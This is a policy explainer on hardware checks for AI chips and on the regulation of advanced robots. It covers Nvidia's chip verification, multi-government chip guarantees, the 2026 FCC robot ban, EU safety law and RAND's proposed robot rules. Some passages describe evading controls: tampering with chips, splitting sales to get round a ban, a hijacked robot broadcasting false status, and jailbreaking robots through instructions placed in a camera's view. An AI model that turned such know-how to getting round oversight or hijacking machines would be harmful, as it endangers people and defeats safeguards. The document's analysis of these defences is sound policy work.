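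According to Nvidia, the signed reports begin with a program on the customer's server that collects measurements of the chip's firmware and settings. The program can read the chip's state but not change it. The chip signs the measurements with its private key, and Nvidia's verification service compares them with the expected values, either daily or on demand. The service returns a pass or a fail, but a chip that fails keeps running.

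Nvidia's integrity check works on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and the H200. The United States licenses sales of a Hopper chip to China, so the check cannot be used on those chips.

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neocloud" providers outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Neoclouds are companies, such as Megaspeed, that specialise in renting out AI chips. By then the software covered more than 100,000 chips, about 0.5% of the 20.2 million AI chips in Epoch AI's count, which includes other makers' chips. Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive told the US Senate Banking Committee that no company could stop smuggling alone (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

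Proving what a whole training run did is much harder than proving that one chip has the right firmware. Petrie and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the secure modes then available on AI chips could not cover work spread across several chips, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation of chips would.

### Rules that several governments can change

A treaty would need rules that its members could revise as AI changed, but that no member could revise alone. Petrie and colleagues propose "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" to build this into the hardware. Each AI chip and its memory would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second, simpler "guarantee processor", and all data going in or out would pass through this processor. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase its private keys, and the chip could no longer sign anything. It could also disable the chip permanently, using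 a circuit kept separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

The owner could use the guarantee processor only to prove claims to others. Alternatively, the processor could enforce rules that could be changed only with the signatures of several key states or a large majority of the members. It might, for example, halt a training run at a FLOP limit, or stop training unless the model took regular safety tests. It could also encrypt a finished model so that the model ran only on approved chips with particular safeguards. This would extend control from a model's training to its use, which is hard to control by limiting the number of chips.

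Chips might have to install an update every three months or stop working, which would keep the rules current. Any state whose signature is essential could then veto an update, and perhaps shut down everyone's chips, by refusing to sign. Petrie and colleagues' idea of a baseline set of rules would soften the effect by letting a chip keep working in small clusters after the full rules expired.

Even a perfect guarantee processor could not detect a user's intentions. Searching a program for security flaws, for example, is the same computation whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them. In an earlier version of the proposal, chips would have enforced all the rules themselves, without the authorities knowing where the chips were or what they were doing. Petrie and colleagues now consider that infeasible, at least at first, and expect early versions to need a register of chips and occasional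 inspections.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that checks in the hardware would be a better safeguard than restricting the publication of models, because restrictions push users towards suppliers that nobody monitors. But it also notes that people can already run and modify small published models on consumer hardware, which has no such checks.

### What exists and what takes years

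Nearly everything that Ansari rated as ready for use in April 2026 operates outside the chip, such as cloud companies' records, electricity monitoring and trade data. The mechanisms inside it are less advanced:

| Mechanism | Who decides | What happens on a breach | Readiness in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location by signal delay | Operator of the landmarks | An alarm | Near-term in software; tamper-resistant hardware needs research |
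| Expiring licence | Regulator | The chip slows or stops | Near-term with existing security features; resisting a state needs research |
| Limits on links | Whoever authorises the groups | Traffic outside the group stays slow | Speculative |
| Metering of FLOP | Regulator or treaty body | A report, or a halt at the limit | Needs research |
| Signed reports | Whoever checks the signatures | A failed check | Near-term for basic reports; proof of a training run needs research |
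| Flexible guarantees | The owner, or several governments jointly | A report, or a blocked operation | Needs research |

Nvidia has since shown that basic location checks and signed reports can work with cooperative customers. A treaty between rivals would also need some of the mechanisms that still require research. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip firms could develop these mechanisms in 18 months to four years, and that deploying them widely enough would take about four more years.

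Deployment takes so long because new circuitry goes only into new chips, and old chips keep working. If the research began in January 2027, the mechanisms would come into wide use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari guesses that chipmaking might stop being concentrated enough for governments to impose such features between about 2032 and 2036. AI could speed up the research, since Petrie and colleagues already expected it to write and check much of the software. It would speed up the replacement of chips less.

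Four years may be too pessimistic for the largest training runs, because the share of computing power matters for them, not the share of chips. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year and every new chip had the mechanism, older chips would provide only a quarter of the total after two years and a sixteenth after four. Still, the chips in Epoch's count would be enough for about a thousand clusters of 20,000 chips each.

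Petrie proposes using firmware updates to restrict chips that have already been sold. Governments could require the update for easy approval of future purchases, and manufacturers could require it for warranty coverage. Once updated, a chip would no longer accept the older, unrestricted firmware. This might work well for large cloud companies, which want to buy more chips and keep their warranties. People who own smuggled chips have neither incentive and would avoid the update.

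### Tampering

An owner has unlimited time and physical access to the chip, which makes it harder to protect than a server that attackers can reach only over a network. The H100's existing security features protect cloud customers' data but do not stop the owner from physically attacking the chip.

Ansari argues that the right level of protection depends on the opponent. A company trying to avoid paperwork would mostly attack the software, and signed firmware is a reasonable defence against that. A well-funded criminal group could also attack individual chips physically. A government with a specialised laboratory could probably defeat any single chip but would struggle to defeat thousands. The worst danger from a government is that it might plant a weakness in every chip by tampering with the design or the factory.

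Advocates of these mechanisms reply that the protection doesn't have to be perfect. Ansari compares it to nuclear safeguards, which aim to ensure that interference leaves evidence for inspectors. This is a good answer for a treaty that admits inspectors, but a weaker one for export controls. No American inspector is likely to see a chip after smugglers have taken it to China, so the protection must work by itself. Even imperfect protection could be a serious nuisance, because the owner of a stolen cluster would have to defeat the licence on every chip.

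### Switches and back doors

Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues against any built-in control that could turn off a chip without the owner's consent. It calls such controls "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and points out that Nvidia's chips are in medical scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars. It cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with a back door that let the government read encrypted messages. Researchers found flaws that outsiders could exploit, and the back door undermined users' trust.

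This argument is strong against a switch that is secret or works instantly from a distance. It applies less well to Petrie's licences, which have no remote connection to attack. A hacker who stole the regulator's private key could issue free licences but could not use it to turn off any chip. It would be more serious if the regulator lost the ability to issue licences, because every chip that depended on them would stop once its allowance ran out. To reduce that risk, owners could keep a few licences in reserve, and the system could accept signatures from any two-thirds of the approved regulators. Limiting the rule to data-centre chips would also spare most of the scanners and cars.

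Better engineering would not prevent deliberate abuse, because whoever issues licences could still refuse them to a political opponent or a country causing trouble in trade talks. The United States already uses chip exports as a bargaining tool, so other governments would have good reason to expect such refusals. Petrie and colleagues reply that chips that only report would give governments no new power to coerce, and that rules requiring approval from several rival powers would be hard for one country to use for its own purposes. Ansari thinks states will reject any design that gives one country the power to disable chips, however good the technology is.

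Nvidia has changed its position on location reporting but not on switches. Its location software was optional when announced, but a year later Nvidia made it compulsory for some customers. US Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of a bill to require chip tracking, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had publicly called such requirements "potentially infeasible". Nvidia did not respond to questions about Foster's account, but its new requirement makes it hard to argue that location checks are infeasible.

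### Buyers' trust

Even the prospect of tracking can put off buyers, or give their government a reason to object. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over what it called "backdoor safety risks" in the H20. Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025) reports that the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips, and claimed that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were mature. China Daily (2025) carried the same claims. Fortune (2025) reports that Nvidia denied its chips have back doors that would let someone control them remotely.

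Neither ground is evidence that the H20 contained a back door. China also wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips, so the security concern may have been partly a pretext. But even though the tracking bill had not passed, it gave Beijing an argument against buying American chips.

Petrie and colleagues would respond by publishing the whole design of the guarantee processor. Experts from rival countries could question each design choice, then take sample chips apart to see whether they matched the published design. This would be slow and could not show that all the other chips matched the samples, but it would give a Chinese buyer much better grounds for trust than a denial from Nvidia.

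Distrust hurts the seller more when the buyer has good alternatives. The United Arab Emirates had none and accepted American conditions. Chinese companies can buy from Huawei, and a mandatory switch in American chips could make them do so sooner, unless a treaty required Chinese chips to have the same switch.

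## What rules apply to advanced robots today?

In 2026 the United States banned new foreign robots because it did not trust their suppliers. China's internet regulator had raised a similar concern in 2025, when it objected to Nvidia's H20 chip over a suspected back door. European, Chinese and international safety rules mostly address accidents, and talks at the United Nations cover weapons that choose their own targets. None of these rules limits how many robots companies may make.

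### The American import ban

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates radio equipment, so it has power over almost any machine with a wireless connection. Most electronic devices need its authorisation before anyone can import, market or sell them in the United States. The FCC also keeps a "Covered List" of equipment that national security officials consider an unacceptable risk, and nothing on the list can get a new authorisation. At first the list named companies, such as Huawei. Since December 2025 the FCC has added whole classes of foreign-made goods, starting with drones and consumer routers. On July 28, 2026, it added "advanced robotic devices" and power inverters, which connect solar panels and batteries to the grid.

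Agencies convened by the White House had sent the FCC a finding on robots the day before, and the law requires the FCC to act on such findings, according to its fact sheet (FCC, 2026). The agencies said that reliance on foreign robots could disrupt the economy and national security. They also said that networked robots are a cybersecurity risk, because hostile actors could use the robots' data to spy on Americans or could "remotely commandeer the robots". The FCC (2026) quotes both reasons in its public notice.

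The agencies' evidence included a software flaw, found in 2026, that exposed camera feeds and indoor maps from thousands of household robots, according to Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026). The flaw is good evidence that home robots can leak private data, but weaker evidence for a ban based on where a robot was built, since American programmers also write flawed software.

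News reports mostly described a ban on humanoids and robot dogs, but the legal definition is much wider. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* sets out four tests, all of which a device must meet:

- It can move over the ground.
- It can work at a distance from a human operator, by following commands, reacting to its sensors or both.
- It weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), including any docking station.
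- It has a sensor, a network connection and software that controls it or collects data.

The connection must also carry at least 200 kilobits per second, which ordinary Wi-Fi easily exceeds. The FCC has confirmed that robot vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers are covered if they meet these criteria, according to K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026). Cars, medical devices, underwater vehicles and fixed industrial robots are exempt, and drones have their own entry on the list.

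The ban therefore applies to robot vacuum cleaners but not to one-tonne welding arms. Denain and Rivière's production figures imply that hundreds of wheeled robots are made for every humanoid or robot dog, so most of the machines the ban covers are vacuum cleaners, although it made headlines for its effect on humanoids.

### What makes a robot foreign

A robot counts as American if it is manufactured in the United States and American components make up more than 65% of its total component cost. The threshold rises to 75% in 2029. The maker's nationality doesn't matter. Suppose an American company assembles a humanoid in Ohio from $20,000 worth of parts, $12,000 of which are American. The American share is 60%, so the robot counts as foreign. Parts from allies also count as foreign, so gears from Japan lower the share as much as gears from China.

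Two law firms describe this test differently. Morrison Foerster says the component requirement does not apply to "commercially available off-the-shelf" products, a category in American procurement law for goods sold widely to the public. Sidley does not mention such a waiver and advises companies to do the cost calculation now. If the waiver applies, a company could perhaps build robots in the United States largely from Chinese parts and sell them freely, so the ban would protect American factories much more than American suppliers.

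### Old models, updates and exemptions

The ban applies only to new models. Companies can still import and sell any number of robots if the FCC authorised the model before July 28, 2026, and people can keep using the robots they own. The ban's effect will therefore grow as makers replace their models, which humanoid companies do often.

Rules from December 2025 would have barred the maker of a robot on the Covered List from changing even the software of an authorised model, so it could not have fixed a security flaw. The FCC avoided this by allowing software updates that protect consumers, at least until January 1, 2029. That was sensible, but a foreign company can still send new software to robots in American homes, so the ban does little about robots already sold if the company itself is the threat.

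The FCC has also begun to make exceptions for hardware. In October 2026 it allowed hardware changes to an already authorised robot for the first time, according to *Covered List Roundup*, an alert by the law firm Wiley. TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside* reports that Intel received a waiver for its foreign-made factory robots.

A foreign maker that wants to sell a new model needs a "Conditional Approval" from the Department of War (the US defence department). The maker must apply by January 1, 2028, and disclose its owners, its suppliers and where it designed the robot and its software. It must also promise to expand production in the United States, give figures for hiring, factory space and investment, and report its progress every quarter. The law firm Morrison Foerster considers approval very unlikely for a company that relies heavily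 on Chinese suppliers.

The first approvals went to four lawn mowers from the Swedish company Husqvarna on September 9, according to Vacuum Wars' *FCC Grants First Conditional Approvals for Foreign-Produced Robots* (2026). The conditions show that the policy is about industry as well as security, because a promise to hire Americans could make the United States less dependent on foreign factories but would not make a lawn mower harder to hack.

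The drone ban suggests that such a listing can reduce trade quickly. Chinese exports of civilian drones to the United States fell 60 to 70% from a year earlier after the FCC listed DJI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Foreign-made robot vacuums caught up in FCC robot ban*. The FCC soon narrowed that listing, and Morrison Foerster expects the agency to refine its robot listing too.

Chen (2026) reports in *FCC robot restrictions cast uncertainty over Unitree and China's consumer robotics exports* that Chinese robot makers were assessing what the ban meant for their future products. CBS News noted in *Humanoid robot imports banned as U.S. targets Chinese products* (2026) that the ban was likely to test relations between the United States and China before President Xi Jinping's planned U.S. visit in September. China could retaliate by restricting the rare earths that robot motors need, as it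 did in response to export controls in 2025.

### Government purchases and the bills in Congress

The FCC's decision does not cover purchases by the federal government. A private warehouse cannot buy a new model of Chinese robot dog, but the decision does not stop the US Army from buying one.

On July 22, 2026, the US House of Representatives passed its annual defence bill. Section 163 would ban the Pentagon from buying, leasing or operating humanoid robots linked to "foreign adversaries" such as China, Russia and Iran, according to *US eyes ban on Chinese humanoid robots as US-China tech rivalry intensifies* (Chen, 2026), a South China Morning Post report. On December 8, the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a text negotiated from the House and Senate versions. Both chambers must pass this text before the president can sign it.

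Another bill, the *American Security Robotics Act of 2026*, would cover the whole federal government. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, introduced it in March. According to Senator Cotton's office, it would bar federal agencies from buying or operating ground robots, including humanoids, made by "foreign entities of concern".

The best-known bill is the GUARD Act, by Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China. It would give national security agencies one year to decide whether communications equipment and services used with certain humanoid and four-legged robots pose an unacceptable risk. PolicyRisk's *GUARD Act of 2026* (2026) explains that the FCC would then have 30 days to list anything they found to pose such a risk. If the agencies missed their deadline, the FCC would have to list everything the bill covers,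 so they could not block a ban by doing nothing.

Six days after the House held a hearing on the GUARD Act, the FCC banned far more than the bill would have. The bill targets China and other adversaries, while the FCC's rule also applies to robots from Japan and Germany. The bill could still matter because the FCC's ban depends on an executive branch finding that a later administration might withdraw. The House Select Committee on China's *Effort to Ban Chinese Robots Moves Forward in House-Passed NDAA* (2026) reports that the House defence bill also requires the Pentagon to start considering a nationwide ban on Chinese robots. The FCC's decision has made that requirement much less important.

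In September 2025, the Commerce Department opened a separate trade investigation into robots and industrial machinery, including the fixed arms that the FCC leaves out. The investigation falls under Section 232 of a 1962 trade law, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security, for example through tariffs or quotas. A quota would limit the number of robots directly, but only those entering the United States. Tariffs on industrial robots would make it more expensive for American factories to automate, and CSIS finds that these factories already install too few robots.

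### Does a ban build an industry?

Supporters of the ban argue that it is much easier to keep a product out than to remove it later. Michael Robbins, who heads a trade association for the uncrewed vehicle industry, told the July hearing that China was repeating in robotics what it had done with drones, and that changing policy would get harder as more Chinese robots came into use, according to IANS's *US lawmakers target Chinese robots over security* (2026). The US experience with telecoms equipment gives the argument some support, since the country has spent years and billions of dollars replacing Huawei and ZTE equipment in its networks.

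The ban could also help American robot makers grow. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Did the FCC just ban foreign robots* describes a protected market in which they "can finally compete". The FCC published a statement of support from Brendan Schulman, an executive at Boston Dynamics, but the company makes a four-legged robot and would face less competition, so his support isn't evidence that the policy will work.

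Kabir (2026), whose company makes robotic systems for American factories, supports the ban in *GrayMatter Robotics CEO* but argues that it only buys time. China has more than two million working industrial robots, about five times as many as the United States, and Kabir attributes this to a long effort to expand factories and supply chains. Kabir wants the American government to invest in production and parts, and to be an early customer for American robots, as it once was for semiconductors. Kabir also warns that protected companies may let their standards slip.

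Kabir's argument is convincing because the ban affects only one market. Chinese makers can still sell to the rest of the world, improve their robots and lower their costs. American companies have to build a supply chain in which most of the parts, by value, are domestic, even though allies such as Japan already make excellent parts. Research could also suffer. Robbins complained that American research institutions increasingly use cheap Chinese robots, and they will now have to pay more or keep using older models. If American humanoids are still much more expensive than Chinese ones in 2029, American companies will have wasted the time the ban gave them.

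### Safety law in Europe

The European Union has no similar ban. Chinese companies may sell any number of humanoid robots there if the robots meet the same safety rules as all others.

The European Union's main law on robots is the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive and applies from January 20, 2027. Before selling a machine, a manufacturer must assess its dangers, reduce them through design and document the result. Under new requirements, machines that move around by themselves must either work in a closed-off area or detect people and obstacles, and a supervisor must be able to stop them from a distance. Manufacturers must also protect safety functions against accidental or deliberate tampering.

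For most machines, the manufacturer can do the assessment itself. But an independent body must check a machine if its safety functions use machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour". It is unclear whether this covers models that learn only before the robot goes on sale, as most robot makers' models do. If it doesn't, many humanoids would need no outside check of the AI that keeps them from hitting people.

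The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties for "high-risk" AI. In the original text, these apply to AI that serves as a safety component of a machine, if the machine needs an independent check. The maker must manage risks, test the system, keep records and allow for human oversight. These duties were due to start in August 2027 for such products, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as August 2028. Some of the act's prohibitions already apply to all AI systems, including those in robots. For example, an employer may not use a robot to read its workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes.

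The Cyber Resilience Act, another EU law, comes closest to addressing the concerns behind the American ban. Since September 2026, makers of connected products have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting. From December 2027, they will also have to design their products securely and fix flaws for years after the sale. These rules should help with the leaking vacuum cleaners, but they would help less where the manufacturer itself is the threat.

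### Machines that fall over

Engineers usually follow standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) to meet such laws. The main one for industrial robots is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. Its first part is for robot makers and its second for companies that install robots in factories. Installers can keep people away with fences or set the robot to stop when a sensor detects someone. Where people and robots share a space, installers can limit the robot's speed and how hard it may press on each part of the body.

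These methods assume that a robot is safe once it has stopped. Cutting the power to a welding arm locks its brakes and holds it in place, but a humanoid that loses power falls over and may land on someone nearby. To stop safely, it might first have to kneel or sit down. It needs its battery, motors and balance software to do that, and a fault in one of them may be what caused the emergency.

ISO has been drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that must actively balance, whether on legs or wheels. In the meantime, companies can keep people and humanoids apart, as the American company Agility Robotics has done in warehouses. That would be hard in a home, where the robot is meant to work near people.

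A safety standard can slow sales if robots have trouble meeting it. It can also speed up sales, because many factories will not let a humanoid work beside their staff until insurers and inspectors agree on a test for it.

### China's standards

China's government treats standards largely as a way to build up its robot industry. In February 2026, a committee under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a framework for standards on humanoids and "embodied intelligence", AI that acts through a body. It covers basic terms, computing, limbs and components, complete robots, applications, and safety and ethics. If robot makers adopt common designs for joints and connectors, suppliers can produce those parts in larger numbers and at lower cost, so the framework is more likely to raise production than to restrict it.

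Chinese officials have worried about having too many robot companies, though for economic reasons. In November 2025 the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans economic policy, warned that China had more than 150 humanoid makers and that very similar products could flood the market. It wanted better ways for companies to enter and leave the industry. This is the closest any official statement on humanoids comes to calling for fewer of them, but it set no limit.

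### Autonomous weapons

No treaty on autonomous weapons is in force, but governments have discussed such weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2023 the convention's members told a group of experts to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to the review conference due in November 2026. Any new protocol to the convention adopted there would take effect only six months after 20 states had accepted it.

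The group's 2025 drafts describe an autonomous weapon as one that can identify or select a target and attack it without a person intervening in those tasks. States could not use such a weapon if it cannot comply with the laws of war, for example because it cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians or because its users cannot predict and control its effects. Other autonomous weapons would remain legal if used with enough human judgement and control. States might have to limit these weapons' targets and where and for how long they operate, and train the people who use them.

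Critics point out that the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate weapons, so the proposed ban would add little. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to prohibit all autonomous weapons that target people, which would be a much clearer rule, but the 2025 drafts did not include it. The limits on area and duration might change military practice more than the ban, because they would apply to weapons that armies want to use.

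Support for a treaty is broad but does not include some of the most important military powers. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a United Nations resolution calling for more talks, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. In September 2025, 42 countries said the draft was a good enough basis for negotiations. But the convention works by consensus, so any member, including Russia, can block a decision. Supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as they did for the treaties on landmines and cluster bombs, but the countries with the most advanced weapons might not join.

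Even a strong treaty of this kind would not restrict robots in general. It would cover an armed drone that picks its own targets but not a million unarmed humanoids. Whether it covered a particular weapon would also depend heavily on software, since an update could make a remotely controlled gun autonomous.

### No common definition, register or export control

Each set of rules was written for a different danger, so they cover different machines:

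| Machine | FCC ban, if a new foreign model | EU Machinery Regulation | 2025 drafts on autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed welding arm | No | Yes | No |
| Home robot vacuum over 4.4 pounds | Yes | No; other EU product laws apply | No |
| Humanoid in a warehouse | Yes | Yes | No |
| Armed drone that selects its own targets | No; separate drone ban | No | Yes |

Only the warehouse humanoid falls under two of the three rules, and neither rule distinguishes it from simpler machines by the range of work it can do. A treaty on general-purpose robots could not simply copy one of these definitions.

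No international body keeps a register of robots either. The FCC authorises models, so its records do not show how many robots of each model are in the country or who owns them. An American hobbyist must register with the aviation regulator to fly a drone that weighs more than 250 grams, but no comparable federal rule applies to the owner of a 75-kilogram humanoid robot.

Export controls on robots are also narrow. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 countries that agree on lists of weapons and sensitive civilian goods, which each member then controls under its own law. The American and European lists closely follow its entry for civilian robots, which covers three special types:

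- robots designed for places where munitions might explode
- robots that can withstand a radiation dose of more than 5,000 grays, about a thousand times what usually kills a person
- robots designed to work above 30,000 metres

A separate list covers robots specially designed for military use. An ordinary humanoid fits none of these descriptions, however capable its software is. Its onboard AI chip might need a licence, and sanctions can block sales to particular buyers or countries. The EU, for example, forbids exports of industrial robots to Russia. These rules depend on the parts or the buyer rather than on what the robot can do.

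Adding humanoids to the Wassenaar list would be difficult because members decide by consensus and Russia is a member. It would also have little effect on supply, since China makes most of the world's humanoids and is not a member. China could restrict exports under its own law, as it did in 2023 for some high-performance drones and their parts, but so far it has been more interested in selling humanoids.

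## How could dangerous robots be restricted without banning useful ones?

The American import ban treats a new foreign lawn mower much like a new foreign humanoid, although a hijacker could do far more with the humanoid. Vermeer and colleagues, whose RAND paper warns of attacks with hijacked robots, would instead base restrictions on what a robot can do and where it works. Simple machines would face few rules, and the strictest would apply to robots that can move around, handle objects skilfully and run a general AI model on their own processors.

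### Design, security and law

The RAND framework starts with safe design. A robot should work safely around people and cope with damage or software faults. If it can't continue, it should go somewhere safe to wait, such as the corner of a room or the side of a road. People should monitor the crucial steps of hazardous work.

Robots also need security, because an attacker could turn even a well-designed robot against the people around it. Makers should protect robots from physical tampering as well as hacking, since someone who can open the case might disable a safety feature or attach something dangerous.

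Governments could also pass laws that make manufacturers liable for harm, set compulsory standards, keep robots out of certain places and ban a few uses. One candidate for a ban is a fully automated operation that makes, assembles and delivers hazardous materials, unless its benefits could justify the extreme risk. Such laws matter most for manufacturers that would otherwise save money by neglecting design and security.

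Vermeer and colleagues also borrow the cybersecurity principle of "least functionality", giving a machine only the features its job requires. A maker would have to justify each extra sensor, joint or processor. This suits a vacuum cleaner, which doesn't need hands, but it fits humanoids badly because their makers want to sell one machine for many jobs, including some the buyer hasn't thought of yet.

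### Nine example rules

Vermeer and colleagues give reasons for nine example rules but say little about the cost of each. Some of the costs are easy to predict:

| Rule | What it could prevent | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| No AGI in the software that controls a robot | An AGI misusing the robot's body | Robots cope less well with unfamiliar tasks |
| No AGI may write or download control software without human approval and supervision | An AI reprogramming robots by itself | Slower development |
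| No wireless reception except from authorised controllers | Hijacking by radio | No help from AI in a data centre |
| Limits on speed, range of motion and force | Injuries and breakages | Slower work and lighter loads |
| Software updates only by wire, at authorised charging stations | Hijacking or faults during an update | Special stations, and trips back to them |
| A secure link for authorised human controllers | Faulty robots wandering into danger | Staff to watch the robots |
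| Receivers for keep-away signals | Robots and drones approaching refineries or aircraft | Transmitters at every protected site |
| Safe-shutdown modes and receivers | Faulty robots hurting people | A new target for attackers |
| Beacons that announce location and status | Collisions and unwelcome surprises | Less privacy for owners |

The rule against AGI in controllers would still allow narrower AI for navigation and particular tasks, even if an AGI had helped to create it. But it is hard to decide where narrow AI ends, because companies already offer control models meant for many tasks. NVIDIA reports that its GR00T N2 model succeeds at new tasks in new environments more than twice as often as leading rivals. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 controls a humanoid's walking, balance and hands, according to Humanoid.guide's *Nvidia humanoid platform powers over 80% of humanoids*. Neither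 is an AGI, but such models will probably become more general each year, and there is no agreed test for when they are too general. A low threshold would ban the software that could make humanoids useful, while a high one might take effect only after dangerous models were in use.

Wired updates would make it harder for an attacker to reprogram robots while they work. They would protect much less against a malicious update from the manufacturer, or from someone who had broken into its servers. A humanoid that runs for an hour or two on a charge would return to its station and receive the bad update the same day. Station operators could reduce this danger by installing each update on a few robots first and waiting before updating the rest, but this would also delay urgent security fixes.

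A robot that receives a shutdown signal must be able to find a safe place to stop. Vermeer and colleagues suggest that a failing robot should avoid people first and critical infrastructure second, then go to a safe area to await repair. A drone with nowhere to land should crash where it would do the least harm. The signal's receiver must work independently of the robot's main software, or a hijacker could switch it off. A hijacked robot could also broadcast that it was working normally.

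Beacons at least have a precedent in American drones, which must already broadcast their identity, location and altitude (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025). The same paper, *Embodied AI*, also describes an attack that a ban on wireless reception would not stop. Robots that run on language models can inherit those models' weakness to "jailbreaks", inputs that get round safety training, so an attacker might put a harmful instruction where the robot's camera will see it, without hacking anything.

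Separately from the nine rules, Vermeer and colleagues suggest banning weapons on civilian robots. Few honest buyers need an armed robot, so the ban would block little legitimate use. It would work better against a drone with a built-in gun than against a humanoid that could pick up a kitchen knife.

### Mobility, hands and computing

Vermeer and colleagues identify three abilities that are most dangerous together. Mobility lets a robot reach a target. Skilled hands let it use doors, tools and controls made for people. Enough onboard computing lets it run an AGI model without a connection that the authorities could cut. A robot that lacks any one of these is less useful to an attacker. For example, a welding arm can't leave its factory, and a self-driving car can't climb stairs or open a valve.

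A robot with all the relevant types of hardware already exists. In June 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced a reference humanoid for researchers that combines a walking body from Unitree, five-fingered hands from Sharpa, and Nvidia's Jetson Thor computer. Nobody knows whether an AGI could run on it, because the computing power an AGI would need is unknown. The robot's software is also far from giving it human dexterity. Deepu Talla, an Nvidia vice-president for robotics, said in November that extremely precise work with five fingers still needed considerable research (Kwon (2026), in *엔비디아 부사장 "자율주행·이동로봇, 초기 상용화 진입…휴머노이드는 아직"[인터뷰]*).

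A ban on the combination would therefore have little effect on sales today, but it could greatly hinder research. Stanford and ETH Zurich are among the institutions due to use Nvidia's design. A government could exempt licensed laboratories, so that researchers could learn what the robots can do while the ban kept them out of homes.

Vermeer and colleagues find few, if any, comprehensive "no regrets" restrictions, which would limit dangerous robots without hurting the economy, because the same abilities usually make a robot both useful and dangerous. A robot strong enough to lift a patient out of bed can also hold the patient down. They still want governments to set up the necessary institutions now, because robot designs are easier and cheaper to change before millions of machines are in use. The only ban they clearly recommend for every civilian setting is on making and selling weaponised,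 generally capable robots that run on AGI.

### At home and at a refinery

Suppose a company wants to sell a 60-kilogram humanoid that folds laundry and tidies up. It has five-fingered hands and a powerful onboard computer. Vermeer and colleagues would usually allow specialised household robots with few regulations, but this one is general-purpose, so it would need closer attention.

Regulators could begin with its speed. At 1 metre per second, the moving robot has 30 joules of kinetic energy:

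½ × 60 × 1² = 30

Halving a laundry-folding robot's speed would reduce the energy of its movement to 7.5 joules, making a collision much gentler, though the laundry would take somewhat longer. A speed limit wouldn't help if the robot fell on someone, so the maker would also have to show that the robot could sit or kneel when something failed. A robot that cared for an elderly person would need a strong lift but a limited grip, to avoid pinching. Wired updates and restricted wireless access would make hijacking harder. The maker would also have to explain why folding laundry required a computer as powerful as the robot's.

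With these safeguards, allowing the robot seems reasonable. The remaining danger is that an attacker could take over thousands at once. Regulators would miss this if they assessed the robot only in a single home, so they would also have to consider how many robots share the same software.

Suppose a refinery buys the same machine. The household limits would offer little protection, because a slow robot with a gentle grip can still open the wrong valve. The refinery would need to control who can give the robot orders, have a person approve hazardous steps and keep the robot away from the storage tanks. Regulators might reject the humanoid and allow a wheeled inspection robot with cameras and no hands. That would follow the principle of least functionality, but people would still have to do the manual work near flammable and toxic materials.

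Rules about place are also weak against mobile robots. They bind the refinery's operator, but a hijacked household humanoid could walk or ride to the refinery from somewhere else. A keep-away signal would stop it only if the hijacker couldn't disable the robot's receiver, so the refinery would still need fences and guards.

European law already contains part of this approach. Perlo and colleagues note that under the EU's Machinery Regulation a machine may not "perform actions beyond its defined task and movement space". This limit is clear for a robot that moves pallets around one warehouse. The maker of a household humanoid would have to list hundreds of tasks or write something as vague as "housework", which would hardly limit the robot.

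Vermeer and colleagues propose certifying robots before sale, with stricter tests for more capable machines and more sensitive places. Each robot would come with a document describing its training, its test results and the settings it was designed for. They doubt that existing consumer-safety laboratories, which test things like materials and locks, could judge such robots, and they point to the Federal Aviation Administration as a model for a dedicated regulator. A robot regulator would have a harder job in one respect, because there would be far more robots than airliners and many would be inside private homes.

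### Getting round a ban

Vermeer and colleagues warn that even law-abiding makers might comply with a ban's strict wording while defeating its purpose. Nvidia's reference humanoid suggests how easily this could happen if a law banned only the sale of the complete combination. One company could sell the body, another the hands and a third the computer, and the customer could assemble them. A ban on owning or assembling the combination would prevent this, but inspectors would then have to check customers as well as manufacturers.

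A company could also sell a robot with a powerful processor and strong motors, use a software lock to keep both below the legal limit, and remove the lock later in an update. A hijacker could remove it too. Physical limits are much safer because an update can't strengthen a weak motor. Regulators should therefore judge a robot by what its hardware could do without software locks, even though this would subject more harmless robots to strict rules.

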